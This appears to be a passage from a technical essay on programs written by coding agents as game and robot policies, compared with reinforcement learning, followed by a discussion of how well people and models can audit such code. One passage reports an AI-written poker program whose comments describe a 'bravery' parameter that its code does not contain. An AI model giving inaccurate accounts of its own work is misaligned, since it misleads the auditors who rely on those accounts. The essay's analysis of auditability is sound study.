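The programs usually needed far fewer steps. Codex needed about 19,000 steps to win 80% of battles between Stalkers and Zealots on the first map, while QMIX needed 1.6 million. In the key-and-door task, Codex reached 80% after 1,789 steps and DreamerV3 after 400,000. The gap was much smaller in walking, where Codex reached the target score after 530,000 steps and the model-free network after 633,000.

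### Retreating and focusing fire

The third battle in the table shows how such a program works. Stalkers shoot from a distance, while Zealots have to get close to hit anything. Leaving out the opening moves and the search for hidden enemies, the main rules are:

```
Stalker:
    if an enemy Zealot is within 2.8 units,
            or is within 5.7 units and this Stalker's last
            recorded shot was fewer than 4 steps ago:
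        step away from the enemies
    otherwise, if a target is in range:
        shoot it

Zealot:
    choose the visible enemy Stalker with the lowest
        2 × distance/9 + 0.2 × health + 0.1 × shield
    if it is in range, attack it; otherwise, move toward it
```

The Stalker shoots, backs away while its weapon reloads, and shoots again, a tactic that players call kiting. To choose a direction, the program treats each enemy as pushing the Stalker away with strength 1/distance. For example, an enemy 2 units to the east pushes it west with strength 0.5, and another 4 units to the north pushes it south with strength 0.25. The Stalker can move in only four directions, so it goes west.

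The Zealot's rule mostly favours the nearest enemy. Health and shields are fractions between 0 and 1. An undamaged Stalker 3 units away scores 0.67 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.97, while one 3.5 units away with half its health and no shield scores 0.78 + 0.1 = 0.88. The Zealot attacks the damaged one because its score is lower. Damage can make up for at most 1.35 units of extra distance.

The Zealots don't communicate, but those standing close together tend to choose the same target. In one recorded battle, all five attacked the same Stalker from step 16 to step 25 and then switched together to another. The programs lost 39% of their units on this map, while QMIX lost nearly all of its own.

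The full program has nearly 200 lines, partly because it includes branches for the other three maps. The program for fighting Zerglings has about 20. It sends each Zealot in a fixed direction at the start, moves them all south, and then has them attack whatever is within reach. A reader can follow it in a few minutes but would need to know the map to see why the opening works.

### What the networks lacked

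Codex may have had an advantage from seeing the source code, which the networks never saw, so the third column of the table shows its results without the code. With only a description of the task and its inputs and outputs, Codex still wrote programs that beat the model-free networks on 15 of the 16 tasks. Source code improved the score on eight tasks, lowered it on three and made no difference on five.

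In the four-rooms task, the task's source code showed that each internal wall has exactly one opening, so once a program saw the opening, it could treat the rest of the wall as solid. It needed 28 moves on average, compared with 34 for programs that had to explore. Among the Box2D tasks, access to the code made the biggest difference in walking, possibly because the file that defines the task also contains a hand-written controller, which Gymnasium provides for testing. Codex could have borrowed from it unless someone removed it.

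The code policies had other advantages even without the source code. GPT-6 Astra's training data presumably included text about kiting, just as GPT-5.4's included text about Atari games. The MiniGrid programs stored maps and clues, but the model-free network chose each move from the current view alone. That is a serious handicap in a task that requires remembering an object, though DreamerV3, which has a memory, never reached 80% on it either. The battle networks may also have needed more training. On the Zergling map, one model-based run first won 80% of its games after 2.0 million steps, just before training ended.

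The way Codex chose its final programs could also have raised their scores slightly. Zhang and colleagues planned to test the programs on held-out seeds, the numbers that determine a game's random events. But they describe the scores with and without source code as validation scores from development, and Codex also used these scores to choose which version to submit. Over 100 games, a program with a true win rate of 85% will often score three or four points too high or too low. Picking the luckiest version could therefore add a few points, but it can't explain a 94-point lead.

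Merler, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*. They had coding agents write programs for 28 simulated robot tasks, and in the main experiment the agents were not given source code. They tested each program on 100 new arrangements of objects and checked afterwards that the agents had not practised on any of them. On the 16 tasks that had a hand-engineered planner, the planner succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 95% for programs by GPT-6 Astra, 82% for those by Claude Opus 5 and 56% for those by GPT-5.6 Sol.

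These results show that agents can write programs that handle new cases, but don't compare those programs with reinforcement learning. Source code mattered most on tasks the agents found hard. It raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 43% to 95% at sorting cluttered blocks, and from 14% to 42% at scooping and pouring small objects.

### When conditions change

Some of the battle programs won far fewer games when Zhang and colleagues cut the units' range of sight from 9 to 5. The win rate of the program for Stalkers and Zealots fell from 100% to 6%. Codex then revised it once without playing any games, and the new version won 34%. In the Marine battle, the win rate fell from 85% to 4%, and the revision lowered it further, to 2%. QMIX won 95% of Marine battles at the shorter range.

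Changing the number of units caused similar problems. The program for 8 Marines against 9 could not read the observations from a battle of another size. After one revision, it won 94% of battles with 10 against 11, but only 14% with 5 against 6 and none with 27 against 30. In MiniGrid, by contrast, a single revision restored perfect scores on three new versions of the obstacle task. A readable program is easy to edit, but finding out whether the edit works may still take practice games.

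### Learning from recordings

Zhang and colleagues also tested offline learning, in which a method learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, without practice. This is useful when practice is expensive or dangerous. The main benchmark, D4RL, scores random behaviour as 0 and an expert reference as 100, though a policy can score above 100. The baselines included networks trained to imitate the recorded behaviour and others trained to improve on it.

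| Tasks | Codex's programs | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a point through mazes | 176.9 | 62.0 |
| Walking through mazes on four legs | 71.7 | 63.0 |
| Kitchen tasks with a robot arm | 90.2 | 54.4 |
| Running and hopping | 59.9 | 80.6 |
| Tasks with a robot hand | 17.4 | 34.8 |

In the point mazes, the programs plan a route along the corridors and steer from one waypoint to the next. The point keeps moving until something slows it down, and it earns reward for each step at the goal, so overshooting loses reward. Near the goal, the program sets a target speed in proportion to the remaining distance and pushes toward that speed. If the point passes the goal, the target reverses and the program brakes. Codex also estimated from the recordings that slowing from 5 units per second to 0.25 takes about half a unit of distance, and used this to decide when to start braking before a turn.

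The kitchen result depended heavily on access to the environment's source code. The programs averaged 90.2 with it and 50.8 without it, which was slightly below the best baseline. The recordings include actions that earn no points, such as turning on the bottom burner. The source code specifies when each object counts as finished, so Codex could identify which recorded movements led to which result. Some of the program's knowledge is still in the recordings, because for each task it looks up recorded movements from similar situations and uses them to predict the next action.

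Many of the running programs also rely on stored examples. The rules banned neural networks but allowed other kinds of fitting, and Codex often chose kernel regression. This method predicts an action from recorded ones, giving more weight to examples from similar situations. In a made-up case, a robot pushed with force 0.5 when it leaned by 0.2, and with force −0.1 when it leaned by 0.6. If it now leans by 0.3, the method might weight these two examples by 0.75 and 0.25, so the robot would push with force 0.75 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.35. Other versions fit an extra number for each example, or fit a small formula to the nearest examples.

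The code for this can be short, but it relies on a lot of data. One hopping program used 48,000 recorded examples. If each consists of the robot's 11 sensor readings and 3 motor commands, that makes about 670,000 numbers, more than the total number of weights in the 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu. A reader can trace an example to the recording it came from, which is impossible with a network's weight, but nobody could work out how the robot will move from reading the examples.

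The fitted programs also did badly where the data was uneven. About three quarters of their gap to the best baseline in running and hopping comes from three sets of recordings made while a network was still learning. On one of these, a walking program predicted the actions in good recordings more accurately than a simpler version, yet it scored only 3.7 and ended up behind its starting point in at least 67 of 100 runs. Zhang and colleagues did not identify a single cause, but point out that a program can copy recorded actions accurately and still fail to reach or stay in good situations when it controls the robot.

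The programs compared best with the networks when there was very little data. For a two-legged running robot, a program given ten recordings scored 41.0, about the same as the average of the recordings themselves. With 1,000 recordings the program reached 42.7, while the best network rose from 40.9 to 49.1. The networks apparently used the extra data to improve on the behaviour they had seen, while the program mostly copied it.

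Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, found a way to keep fitted numbers easier to interpret. For simulated robots, a language model writes a list of features, such as body angle, leg position and a steady rhythm. A random search then fits a weight for each pair of feature and motor, and the program calculates

motor command = sum of (weight × feature), limited to the allowed range

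A reader can say what each weight means, such as how strongly the back thigh responds to the body's tilt. One such program made its robot run 212 metres in 1,000 steps. A program for a humanoid robot scored 473 even though the robot finished 0.44 metres behind where it started, because it earned points just for staying upright.

Ahmed and colleagues also compared programs with PPO on six Atari games, this time without separate fitting. After PPO had trained for 20 million steps, the programs led on three games and trailed on the other three. The researchers scored each run by its best single playthrough, which favours lucky results. The results still roughly match Weng's Atari runs, in which code learned faster at first but PPO caught up.

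### From checking moves to choosing them

Code can also take over only part of the decision. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, started from a basic weakness of language models, which is that they often break the rules of a game. In one chess competition, illegal moves caused 78% of the losses by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model. The researchers had the same model write code to prevent this, in three forms that give the code more and more control:

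- As a verifier, the code checks a move that the model has proposed. If it is illegal, the model tries again.
- As a filter, the code produces a set of legal moves and the model ranks them.
- As a policy, the code chooses the move and the model takes no part in the game.

Lou and colleagues don't give scores for the filter. They tested the verifier's code on 145 text games, including chess, Sudoku and many variants. Writing the code took an average of 14.5 rounds of revision, and all the moves it generated in new test games were legal. When the model itself played, a few illegal moves still got through, including 3.4% of those in a sliding-tile puzzle.

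With the verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 56% of its two-player games against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38%. But a verifier, like a proof checker, can only reject bad answers.

For the final step, Lou and colleagues used 16 one-player games and had the model revise each program up to 256 times.

| Player | Average reward |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 0.635 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.673 |
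| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.707 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a verifier | 0.745 |
| GPT-5.2-High, with extended reasoning | 0.844 |
| Code alone | 0.870 |

The code had the highest average score, but against GPT-5.2-High it won three games, lost five and tied eight. Its wins were large and all came in puzzles, such as peg jumping, where it scored 1.00 against 0.43. Its worst loss, 0.46 against 1.00, was in a game about finding the best of several options with uncertain rewards. GPT-5.2-High played each game only five times, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The GPT-5.2 tests cost about $640, while running the code cost almost nothing.

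The Minesweeper program is an example of these policies. The player uncovers squares, and each number gives the count of mines in the squares around it. If a 2 has one known mine and one unknown square beside it, the program marks the unknown square as a mine. It can also combine two clues: if there is one mine among squares A and B, and one among A, B and C, then C is safe. If no square is certainly safe, the program estimates the risks and picks the lowest. For squares far from any clue, it assumes that the board has 10 mines, so its estimate would be wrong for any other number. The program scored 0.94, compared with 1.00 for GPT-5.2-High.

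Lou and colleagues left two-player games out of this last step because a good move depends on what the opponent will do. Predicting that often requires searching through possible replies during the game, which a program can do only if it also contains a model of the game's rules. They expected such models to be hard to write for text games.

### Writing the rules and searching them

A code world model is a program that contains the rules of a game but no strategy. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists the functions such a program needs, which return the position after a given move, the legal moves, the player whose turn it is, the final rewards and what each player can see. A standard search program can use these functions to plan.

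In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write such programs for ten games, including four they invented so that the model could not have seen them before. For each game, the model received the rules in English and recordings of five plays. Automatic tests compared the program's predictions with the recordings, and the model fixed errors until every test passed or it ran out of attempts.

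The search then ran 1,000 simulations before each move, concentrating on the moves that had done best so far. It usually estimated a new position's value by playing random moves to the end of the game.

In the five games without hidden information, this combination beat Gemini 2.5 Pro when Gemini chose its moves directly, and it played about as well as the same search with the real rules. It beat or matched Gemini in all ten games except Hand of War, one of the invented card games.

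Hidden cards make the task harder because the program needs another function to guess the opponent's cards by producing possible histories consistent with what the player has seen. In gin rummy, which has complicated scoring, the program still got more than a fifth of the test cases wrong after 500 calls to the language model. It beat Gemini anyway, mainly because Gemini forfeited many games by failing to make a valid move.

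An auditor can check a code world model line by line against the rulebook, which is easier than judging a strategy. However, the moves come from search, as in a chess engine.

A program can pass every test and still have some rules wrong. The program for a bargaining game passed all the tests based on its recordings but got 1.7% of new cases wrong. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), a code world model with search beat the language model that wrote it 29 games to 1 at Connect Four. But as the title suggests, accurate predictions on test cases don't always lead to good play. Recordings of random games may include few of the positions that strong players reach, and a mistake in the rules for those positions could mislead the search.

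## Code policies that play with and against other agents

In the StarCraft battles, every Zealot ran a copy of the same program, so the Zealots tended to choose the same target without communicating. A Zealot running someone else's program might have attacked a different Stalker. It is harder for a program to cooperate with an unfamiliar partner than with a copy of itself because a task often allows several equally good conventions, and partners that follow different ones fail.

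Suppose one cook can see whether a customer wants onion or tomato soup, and a second cook has to make it. The first cook can signal by standing on the left or the right. The correct soup earns 20 points and the wrong one loses 20. "Left means onion" and "left means tomato" are equally good conventions if both cooks use the same one. The first cook can also press a button that displays the order to both of them, but this deducts 5 points.

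A player's self-play score is its average result with a copy of itself. A method's cross-play score is the average result when players from separate runs of that method are paired. If each run picks one of the two signals at random, the self-play score is 20, but only half of the cross-play pairs match, so the cross-play score is 0. A method that always uses the button scores 15 on both. Training by self-play alone therefore favours signalling, while a player who expects to meet strangers should press the button. Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a partner one has never practised with.

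### Kitchens and hidden colours

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents could write programs that play well with independently written partners. Each agent had two hours per program and could not use the internet or see the simulator's source code. It was told to write for these unfamiliar partners but could test a program only in self-play, so it had to judge for itself which version would work best with them. Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes wrote stand-in partners to practise with.

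The researchers ran each agent six times per game, in separate sessions with differently worded instructions, and then played 1,024 games with each pairing of the resulting programs. The programs ran without a language model.

In Overcooked V2, two cooks share a kitchen and only one can see the recipe. Some layouts have a button like the one above. In others, the second cook can watch which ingredient the first puts in the pot, and in still others the two have to work out a signal during the game. The table gives self-play scores, then cross-play scores, except in the third column, which gives the best cross-play score of any trained method.

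| Layout | Networks trained by self-play | Best trained method | GPT-6 Astra's programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, simple | 172 / 36 | 112 | 198 / 191 |
| Demonstration, wide | 195 / 40 | 62 | 213 / 211 |
| Button, simple | 154 / −55 | 46 | 138 / 137 |
| Button, ring | 164 / −12 | 83 | 152 / 150 |
| Signals, simple | 145 / −81 | 7 | 161 / 155 |
| Signals, wide | 194 / −30 | 23 | 214 / 177 |

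In both button layouts, the networks scored a few points higher than the programs in self-play. The networks lost points when paired with partners from other training runs, while the programs lost almost none when paired with each other. Programs by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 beat every trained method in cross-play on all six layouts. Programs by smaller models did much worse, and GPT-5.6 Luna's scored only 8 and 4 on the signal layouts.

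One of GPT-6 Astra's programs for the simple button layout has about 145 lines. In it, the cook who knows the recipe watches how quickly the partner fills the pot. After the pot empties, the cook waits 3 steps before pressing the button if the partner adds an ingredient every 6 steps, and 11 steps if the partner adds one every 24. The cook presses the button again if the partner adds the wrong ingredient.

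A program for one of the signal layouts scores four possible signals for each ingredient and picks the one with the lowest score. A signal that has already produced the right ingredient scores 0 to 3, an untested one at least 10, and one that produced the wrong ingredient over 100. If the program tries signal D for tomato and the partner adds onion, D's score for tomato rises to 104, and the program tries B next, which has the lowest score at 11. If B works, its score drops to 1 and the program keeps using it for tomato. D's score for onion also drops to 1, so the program can use D when a recipe needs onion.

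The second game, Yokai, uses face-down cards in several colours. On each turn, a player looks at two cards in private, moves one, and then reveals or places a hint. The players have to group the cards by colour and end the game when they think they have succeeded. In the nine-card version with perfect memory, networks trained by self-play scored 7.5 with themselves but 1.6 in cross-play. The best trained method reached 4.8 in cross-play, compared with 7.3 for GPT-6 Astra's programs. In two harder versions, the trained methods scored almost nothing even in self-play, while the best programs scored 6.9 and 8.0 in cross-play. Pairs of people averaged 5.7 in the first of these versions, but over only 25 games.

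### Hanabi and its human conventions

Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a token to tell a partner which of the partner's cards have a certain colour or number. The team builds a stack from 1 to 5 in each of five colours, for a maximum score of 25.

Hints in Hanabi are scarce, so experienced players give them extra meanings. H-Group, a community that has played the game since 2016, documents a long list of these conventions, which its members agree on before a game. The blogger vEnhance recalls that before he learned them, his games were mostly guesswork and rarely ended in a perfect score.

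Suppose the stacks have reached red 3, yellow 4, green 3, blue 3 and purple 2, and Alice tells Bob that his second-oldest card is a 4. The hint alone doesn't rule out a purple 4, which Bob can't play yet. Under the conventions, Alice can use a hint to warn Bob not to discard a card, but only if the hint includes the card he would discard next, which is normally his oldest card without a hint. Her hint doesn't include that card, so it means Bob should play the 4, which must be red, green or blue.

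In plain words, one of GPT-6 Astra's programs interprets a hint like this:

```
the card may be playable, either now or after
        other cards that players already have hints about
if it is the next card due for discarding, it may instead be:
    the last copy of a card the team still needs (except a 5)
    a 2 or a 5, if the hint was a number
```

Chirra and colleagues gave some agents the first level of these conventions in writing. They then paired the programs with outside partners, which were two neural networks trained on human games and the Will-Hanabi bot. The bot is a deterministic program meant, according to its developer will-hanabi-bot, for playing with people who follow the conventions.

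| Player | Self-play | Cross-play | With networks trained on human games | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks trained by PPO | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| The same, with more random exploration | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning, best version with human-trained networks | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra's programs, no conventions | 19.7 | 19.4 | 17.0 | 12.1 |
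| GPT-6 Astra's programs, with conventions | 21.5 | 21.1 | 17.9 | 20.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's programs, no conventions | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's programs, with conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra's programs | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |
| Hybrid based on Claude Fable 5.1's programs | 24.3 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

Off-belief learning discourages networks from reading private meanings into a partner's moves. The best code policy in self-play, from GPT-5.6 Sol without conventions, scored 21.9, about two and a half points below the networks.

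The last column shows the opposite pattern. The networks scored only 4 to 6 with the Will-Hanabi bot, while programs that followed the written conventions scored about 20, close to the bot's 21.1 with itself. This comparison favours the programs, because nobody gave the networks the conventions, and standard training methods have no way to use written instructions. Without the written conventions, Fable's programs still scored 14.9, possibly because Fable had already learned the conventions from its training data. In a quiz, the models could describe most of the conventions from memory.

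Cross-play scores can also mislead, because players from one method can play well with each other and still play badly with an outsider. The networks in the second row of the table scored 24.4 with each other but 4.4 with the Will-Hanabi bot. Chirra and colleagues had no similar outside partner for Overcooked V2 and Yokai. They did pair programs written by different models, and these pairs still beat the best published cross-play scores for trained networks. None of the experiments involved human partners.

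### A network that learns from the program

Chirra and colleagues suggest that the programs trail in self-play because Hanabi players have to revise their beliefs about their own cards from a long series of moves, which is hard to write as rules. A network with memory can learn to do this over billions of training steps.

To combine the two, they trained a network by self-play and added a penalty for departing from the program's choices:

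penalty = −0.2 × ln(probability that the network gives to the program's move)

The penalty is 0.14 if the network gives that move a probability of 0.5, and 0.60 if the probability is 0.05. The network can still choose a different move from the program's when the other move earns enough extra points.

In two-player games, the hybrids scored nearly as high as the best networks in self-play, and higher than both the networks and the programs when paired with the Will-Hanabi bot. With the bot, their lead over the programs was slight in three-player games and gone in five-player games, where the hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 20.0 and the programs themselves scored 20.9. Networks trained by self-play alone scored far lower, at 11.9.

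These results fit the explanation about long histories but don't test it. Training a hybrid that can remember only the last few moves would be a more direct test, because its score should fall if the explanation is right. The programs may also have fallen short because two hours was too little time.

The hybrid loses the main advantage that code offers an auditor, because the finished player is a network. The readable program influences training, but nothing forces the network to follow it during a game.

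### What the programs contain

The average length of the programs ranged from 133 lines for GPT-5.6 Luna to 316 for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra's averaged 182, so better programs were not always longer. But the lines are dense. Astra's Hanabi program, at about 373 lines, scores each possible action with hand-set constants. A colour hint that covers two new cards and makes one of them playable gets

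5 + 2 + 2 × 0.75 + 0.2 = 8.7

before other adjustments. Playing a card that is certain to fit gets at least 16, and a hint that saves an important card from being discarded gets an extra 1,000. A reader can see the order of priorities from these numbers, but not why a new card should be worth 0.75.

Chirra and colleagues print three complete programs, all by GPT-6 Astra, and none contains trained weights. The Hanabi program calculates a gradient, which is usually a sign of training, but only to quickly count the arrangements of unseen cards that fit the hints. The researchers don't report whether they banned or looked for trained weights in the hundreds of other programs. The agents had a graphics processor, so they could have trained a small network.

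The researchers also checked whether the models might have remembered solutions. When they asked about the six layouts of Overcooked V2, GPT-6 Astra got none of the names right and could not explain how to coordinate in them. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 named all six, but no model could draw any of them exactly. On two layouts that the researchers designed themselves, Astra's programs scored 66 and 77 in cross-play, compared with 31 and 36 for networks trained by self-play. (In self-play, the networks scored 90 and 80, and Astra's programs 74 and 81.)

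The new layouts make it very unlikely that the programs depended on memorised solutions. The quiz is weaker evidence, since a model's programs may draw on knowledge that its quiz answers don't show. Neither test rules out help from general knowledge about cooking games or from shared habits. Six runs of the same model may all treat "left" as the first ingredient because they share the same training text, and different models are trained on much of the same text. Chirra and colleagues reply that people cooperating with strangers also rely on a shared sense of what actions mean.

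### Programs written to beat an opponent

In competition, a fixed strategy that beats one opponent may lose to the next. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a growing collection of Python players. In each of 20 rounds, their method finds the mixture of existing players that is hardest for the others to beat, and the language model then writes a program to beat that mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a collection containing only "always rock" leads to "always paper" and then to "always scissors", at which point the hardest mixture to beat is a third of each.

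The standard version of this method trains a neural network in each round instead. Hennes and colleagues compared the two versions in 1,000-throw matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs from old competitions. Playing at random is safe but gains nothing on average, so a good player has to find patterns in its opponent's throws. The table shows throws won minus throws lost.

| Player | Average over 43 opponents | Worst average result |
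|---|---|---|
| Standard method with trained networks | −109 | −423 |
| Code, improved by evolutionary search | 51 | −25 |
| Code, with up to ten revisions per program | 160 | −38 |
| Regret minimisation, trained by self-play | 165 | −16 |
| Gemma 3, a language model choosing every throw | 193 | −67 |

The code easily beat the trained networks, but they are a weak baseline because random play would easily beat them too. Regret minimisation, which learns from how much better other choices would have done, did slightly better than the code on both measures without using a language model.

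The program with the highest average, 238, has about 340 lines. It runs 32 simple predictors of the opponent's next throw, such as "the same as last time". Each predictor's score shrinks by 1.5% per throw and rises by 1 after a correct prediction. Its vote is weighted by the fifth power of its score, so a predictor with a score of 10 has a weight of 100,000, while three predictors with scores of 6 have a combined weight of 23,328. As in the text compressors, the procedure is readable, but the numbers it relies on change during play. Hennes and colleagues picked this program after seeing the results, so its average overstates what the method usually achieves.

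They also tested 100-hand matches of Leduc poker, which uses only six cards. The code from evolutionary search averaged 49 points against three opponents, compared with 40 for a near-perfect fixed strategy and 13 for the trained networks. The code lost by only 4 points to the near-perfect strategy, but the other two opponents were trivial: one always calls, and the other folds whenever it can. The code's lead over the fixed strategy came entirely from matches against the opponent that always calls.

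The best poker program counts how often its opponent folds and estimates the value of a raise as

P(fold) × pot + (1 − P(fold)) × (chance of winning × final pot − cost of raising)

Suppose the pot is 4, a raise costs 4 and the program has a 30% chance of winning. If the opponent never folds, raising is worth 0.3 × 12 − 4 = −0.4, while staying in for free is worth 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so the program doesn't raise. If the opponent folds 90% of the time, raising is worth 3.56, so it bluffs.

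According to its comments, the program reduces its whole strategy to a single "bravery" parameter that adapts to the opponent, but the code contains no such parameter. In the conference version of their paper, Hennes and colleagues list "bravery" parameters among the features they found by inspecting the generated code. Other programs may contain them, but anyone who relied on the comments in this one would have misunderstood how it bets.

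## How much code a person can audit

A careful reader could have compared the poker program's comments with its code and noticed that the code had no "bravery" parameter. But before calling a program hand-auditable, we need to know how many such mistakes a reader is likely to find, and how long that would take.

### Reading speed and faults found

Most of the evidence comes from code review, in which programmers read each other's changes before putting them into use. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* describes about 2,500 reviews at the networking company Cisco. Reviewers found fewer defects per thousand lines when they reviewed more code at once or read faster. The article recommends reviewing about 200 lines at a time, never more than 400, at under 500 lines an hour. However, a company that sells review software ran the study, and reviewers may have read faster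 because the code had few defects.

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, controlled statistically for such differences in two sets of programs, one of 371 and the other of 246. Programmers who read at 200 lines an hour or less caught more than half of the defects, but they were checking their own code.

In a controlled experiment, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, 2024) planted 48 issues in 12 programs of 75 to 528 lines. The issues ranged from misleading comments to a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal. Most affected how easy the code was to maintain rather than what it did. The 29 participants, nearly all professional developers, spent roughly 40 minutes on each review. Without AI help, they found a median of 50% of the planted issues.

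One careful reader misses about half the faults, even in a short program on a familiar subject. If each reader independently missed half, two readers together would miss a quarter and five would miss 1/2⁵, or about 3%. Real readers would do worse, because a fault that one person finds hard to see is probably hard for the others too.

### People watching a transparent model

Finding faults in code is different from noticing when a readable model makes a mistake. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people notice such mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula.

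In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw the same apartments. Some had a model that used two facts about each apartment, its floor area and number of bathrooms, and others had a model that used eight. Half of each group could see the formula, and the other half saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same in all four groups, so only the presentation differed. A fifth group had no model.

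People who could see the two-fact formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people given the hidden eight-fact model, although following them would have made their estimates more accurate.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised the price by $700,000. People who could see the formula corrected this overestimate less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices divided by ten, found the same result.

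In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they learned about the model, and seeing the formula no longer made a difference. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. People who saw the formula did worse again when there was no warning, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself.

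The length of the formula mattered as well. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight terms predicted the model's output less accurately than any other group, including people who saw no formula. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the rest.

These participants were members of the public judging one apartment at a time, not auditors searching a formula for faults. The researchers did what an auditor would do when they saw the large value for bathrooms and worked out which apartments the model would get wrong. A readable model therefore seems to help people who look for its bad cases in advance, but not necessarily people who watch it make predictions.

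### Why line count misleads

Weng's *Learning Beyond Gradients* contrasts a clean 500-line program with a tangled 80-line one by their coupling complexity, the number of connected rules, stored values, tests and past decisions that someone has to consider at once when making a change. Weng had coding agents in mind, but human readers face the same problem.

Two rules are enough to cause trouble. This invented program controls the roof vents of a greenhouse:

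```
vents = "closed"
if temperature > 30:
    vents = "open"
if humidity < 50:
    vents = "closed"
set_vents(vents)
```

Suppose a greenhouse program has two rules. The first opens the vents when it is hot, to cool the plants, and the second closes them when the air is dry, to keep in moisture. On a hot, dry day the second rule cancels the first, so the vents stay closed and the greenhouse overheats. Swapping the rules would keep the vents open and dry out the plants instead. A programmer might test the program on a hot, humid day and a cool, dry one, which would run every line and give the right answers without revealing the conflict.

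Cyclomatic complexity, a standard measure, also fails to reflect the problem. For a simple program like this, it is the number of decisions plus one, or 3. It would still be 3 if the second rule controlled a lamp and could not interfere with the vents.

The number of pairs of rules that might interfere is a better measure of the work than the number of lines. A tangled program might have 40 rules of two lines each, all of which change the same values. That makes 40 × 39/2 = 780 pairs, which would take 13 hours to check at one minute per pair. A clean program might have 50 rules of ten lines each, divided equally into ten separate parts. It would need 100 checks between rules in the same part and 45 between parts, which would take less than two and a half hours at the same rate. The tangled program is less than a sixth as long as the clean one but takes over five times as long to check.

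Layout also affects how hard code is to read. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) cites an eye-tracking experiment in which programmers' eyes rested on each point for less time when the code had fewer nested conditions.

### Faults that someone has hidden

Auditing is harder when the code's author is trying to deceive the reviewer. In *Hack-a-Vote*, Bannet, Price and colleagues (2004) describe a demonstration voting program of about 2,000 lines that they wrote and used for a course assignment at Rice University. They concluded that faults were easy to add to such a program and difficult to find in an audit.

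Ka-Ping Yee and David Wagner ran a similar exercise with Pvote, a voting program designed to be as easy to verify as possible. Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013) reproduces Wagner's account. The reviewers knew that a marked 100-line region contained at least one deliberate bug. They had a written argument for why the original program was secure, and they could question Yee and Wagner, who promised to answer truthfully about anything the reviewers could check independently.

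Few auditors get that much help. Yee and Wagner had also chosen a bug that would survive the usual election test, in which officials cast at least one vote for each candidate and check the totals. Testing may reveal an accidental fault that every reader misses, but someone hiding a fault can design it to pass the tests. The 50% that developers found in Tufano and colleagues' experiment is therefore probably too high an estimate for deliberately hidden faults.

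### Reviewing with help from a model

Coding agents can now write code much faster than people can read it, so an auditor may want another model's help. In some of Tufano and colleagues' reviews, developers started from comments written by GPT-4, which had found 42% of the planted issues on average. The developers found a median of 50%, the same as without help. They kept most of GPT-4's comments, added many minor points and saved no time. They also concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had commented on. Across all reviews, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 when they worked alone.

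In a third set of reviews, developers started with comments that identified every planted issue, which they believed a model had written. They kept nearly all the comments but saved no time, because they had to check each one against the code.

Newer models are much better at this than GPT-4. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 changes to public software, each with a bug that people later confirmed. Claude Opus 5 named the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, at about $3 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, which they used to represent February 2026, did so 47.7% of the time.

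The original human reviewers caught 50% of these bugs, but only because the researchers chose equal numbers of caught and missed bugs. Combining the human and AI reviews would have caught 82.1%, missing almost a fifth of the known bugs. The number of undiscovered bugs in the changes is unknown, and the benchmark doesn't count false alarms.

Like people, the models did worse on larger changes and on bugs that a reader could not see in the changed lines alone. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on a company's private code, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the rest of the project to find. Comments sometimes misled the models, and a comment like the one about "bravery" might have misled them too.

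Adding more models doesn't necessarily fix a shared blind spot. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small tests on five Python functions, each with one planted bug. Claude caught all the textbook bugs, such as a wrong rule for leap years, but its detection rate for bugs that depended on specialist knowledge ranged from 0% to 100%. One function estimated a rate between two known values using the wrong method. All five of Claude's reviews questioned whether the data was sorted, but they missed the bug and declared the code correct. Detection rates also ranged from 0% to 100% when four tools using models from three companies reviewed the code. Five functions are too few to estimate how often models share a blind spot.

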